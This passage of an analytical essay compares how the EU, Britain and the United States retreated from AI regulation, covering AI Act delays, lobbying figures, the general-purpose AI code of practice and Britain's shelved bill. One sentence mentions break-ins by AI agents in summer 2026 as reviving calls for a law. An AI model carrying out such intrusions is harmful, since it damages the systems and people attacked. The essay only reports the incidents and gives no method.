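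(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 60 per cent

Industry also influences the standards, because company engineers sit on the committees that write them. Birhane and colleagues cite investigations that found the tech industry had an outsized influence on these committees, although that doesn't mean companies slowed the work on purpose.

The trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope asked for the duties for high-risk AI systems to start at least 12 months after the standards were ready. The Commission proposed a six-month delay for most systems, with a final deadline of December 2027. Parliament and the Council then removed the link to the standards and kept the deadline. If the standards appear in June 2027, the duties will still apply from December 2027, whereas the associations' proposal would have delayed them until at least June 2028.

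| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Law adopted in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027, or earlier if standards were ready | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products | August 2027 | August 2028, or earlier if standards were ready | August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Act applies directly | No exemption | Exempt, but the Commission may add AI safety rules under machinery law |
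| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |
| Enforcement of duties for general-purpose models | August 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026 |

Apart from the delay, companies got less relief than expected, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026), published on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. The exemption for machinery mainly helps industrial manufacturers, not AI developers.

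The last row matters most to frontier developers. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce their duties since August 2026, and ComplexDiscovery noted that the delay did not change that date. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The EU therefore kept binding rules of the kind that Trump revoked, although it delayed rules like those that Colorado weakened.

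### Lobbying in Brussels

Most figures on tech lobbying in Brussels come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence and opposed the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package on AI and data. Both groups draw on the EU's Transparency Register, where organisations declare their own annual lobbying spending on all subjects.

By their count, the tech industry was spending €113 million a year on lobbying in 2023 and €151 million a year in October 2025. Their June 2026 figure of €73 million covers only the 23 tech companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. Meta declares the most of any company, at €10 million or more, which is less than half of what it spent in Washington in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that eleven tech companies spent $20 million on American federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026.

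Those 23 organisations have raised their declared spending by 58 per cent since 2020. Judging by the groups' totals, the largest lobbies in all other industries raised theirs by about 47 per cent over the same period, before adjusting for inflation. Tech lobbying has grown somewhat faster, but most of its growth matches a rise across industries.

All these numbers are rough. According to Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament, registration is not legally mandatory and false entries carry no effective sanctions. LobbyControl itself considered at least 16 of the 189 largest declarations implausibly high.

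The EU's meeting records are more useful, because American filings don't name the officials whom lobbyists met. In the first half of 2025, big tech companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament, or about three per working day in total, according to *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025). AI was the most common subject, according to *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (MLex, 2025).

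*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, 2026) reports that Meta has met far-right members of the European Parliament 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the whole previous term. The increase is probably real, but the figures overstate it because Parliament only began requiring all its members to publish such meetings in late 2023, and the far right won more seats in 2024.

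The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with requests from companies and their associations, and finds close matches for seven of the eight changes examined. Only three of the eight concern the AI Act, while the rest concern privacy law. The comparison starts from changes the Commission proposed, so it leaves out requests the Commission refused. Meta, for example, wanted to pause the whole AI Act, and later complained in a paper for the Irish government that the Omnibus "falls significantly short".

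There is better evidence of unequal access. The Commission held five "reality check" workshops while preparing the package. Of the 138 attendees, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. A workshop on compliance costs will naturally attract companies, but with so few critics present, officials would have heard little about the purpose of the rules. The Commission also invited written comments from anyone, and many of the quoted company requests come from those, but it did not carry out a full impact assessment. A coalition of 127 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the plans before the Commission published them, according to The Record's *Civil society decries digital rights ‘rollback’*.

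### The dispute over the code of practice

The AI Act describes the duties of general-purpose model developers only briefly, so a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code between late 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand participants commented on it, and developers had separate workshops. Birhane and colleagues, relying on other researchers' work, say each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional.

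The final code requires developers of the most capable models to assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It treats discrimination and other threats to rights only as matters to consider when developers look for further risks. A civil rights group could fairly call that a defeat, but on catastrophic risks the code is stricter than any American federal rule.

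Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code went far beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The signatories agreed to safety plans, incident reports and some outside evaluation, which resemble requirements in SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI and Google had opposed. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way.

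The drafts are public, so a researcher could trace each weakened passage. But they would also need the companies' comments on each draft and the experts' reasons for changing it to attribute the changes to lobbying. The experts may have cut some passages because lawyers advised that a code can't add duties to the law it explains.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain had no binding AI law to withdraw, but it was preparing one. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After winning the election that July, it was due to announce a bill in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws. Ministers removed the bill at the last minute without saying why, according to Nover's *From Sunak to Starmer*. Trump had not yet been re-elected, so pressure from his administration can't explain this first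 delay.

The UK's planned AI bill would have required companies to give their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that in early 2025 ministers put the bill off until at least the summer because they feared a backlash from Washington. One Labour source told The Guardian that there were still no firm proposals. Another said a bill had been ready before Christmas, but ministers worried it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

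That June the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament instead. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* describes a plan for the bill to cover copyright, which Elton John and other musicians were already fighting the government over. Unlike a short bill on safety tests, a comprehensive one could not pass without settling that dispute. The delay came despite public support for regulation. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 88 per cent of Britons wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

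The comprehensive bill did not appear either. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills but no further regulation of AI. One of the bills would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

Britain discloses less than the United States or the EU about who might have influenced these decisions. Consultant lobbyists must register, but companies' own staff don't have to, and registered lobbyists don't have to report what anyone spends. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings, but usually describe the subject in a few words. Kyle signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July, which covered possible investment in data centres. The agreements show that both companies had access to him and that he wanted their investment, but not that either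 asked him to drop the bill.

Ministers defend the delay by arguing that existing regulators can police particular uses of AI, and that voluntary agreements already give the AI Security Institute early access to new models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every leading Western model, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported. But that access depends on American goodwill. The Trump administration later blocked testers outside the United States from such models, and by October the institute had regained access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Ministers who value that access have a reason not to impose duties that Washington dislikes, even if no company asks them to hold back.

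The break-ins by AI agents that summer revived the case for a law. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to progress without government support. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had not revived Labour's own bill. In October Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill that could cover reporting of serious AI incidents. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

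### What three cases can show

| | United States (federal) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super PACs opposed to AI rules | From August 2025 | None | None |
| Company lobbying | Heavy | Heavy | Present; spending undisclosed |
| Political change in 2024 | To the right | Parliament to the right; same Commission president | To the left |
| Wider deregulation programme | Yes | Yes | Partly |
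| Pressure from Trump's administration | – | Tariff threats | Reported fear of a backlash |
| Binding rules for frontier developers in late 2026 | No general statute | In force | None |

The comparison shows that a government can retreat from AI regulation without super PACs. It can also do so without moving to the right, since a Labour government delayed the British bill. Either factor could still have mattered in the United States, where super PACs might have made the retreat go further.

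The comparison can't test the effect of lobbying in the same way, because AI companies lobbied all three governments. That test would need a government that had similar technology and economic worries but that the companies had largely ignored. Few such governments exist, and the companies would probably have ignored them because those governments had no plans to regulate.

The three cases also influenced one another. If British ministers delayed their bill to please Trump, the delay was partly a result of the American retreat rather than a separate example of it. Europe had no super PACs of its own, but American election money could still have affected it, because donors helped to elect a president who then threatened countries over their technology rules.

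Draghi's report, the European leaders' first call for action on it and Labour's first omission all came before Trump won the 2024 election. Both retreats therefore had causes at home, mainly anxiety about growth and about falling behind the United States and China. American pressure could have prolonged or deepened the retreats.

Comparing rules within the EU avoids some of these problems, because the same institutions faced the same American threats over both sets of duties. The institutions delayed the duties for high-risk systems but kept the date for enforcing those on general-purpose models. Frontier developers lobbied hard, yet their obligations survived. The delayed duties affect thousands of businesses, many of them European, and lacked finished standards. The duties for general-purpose models affect a few companies, mostly American, and already had a code of practice. Either difference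 could explain the result better than the size of the developers' lobbying budgets. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the Commission proposes another delay anyway, late standards will no longer be a good explanation.
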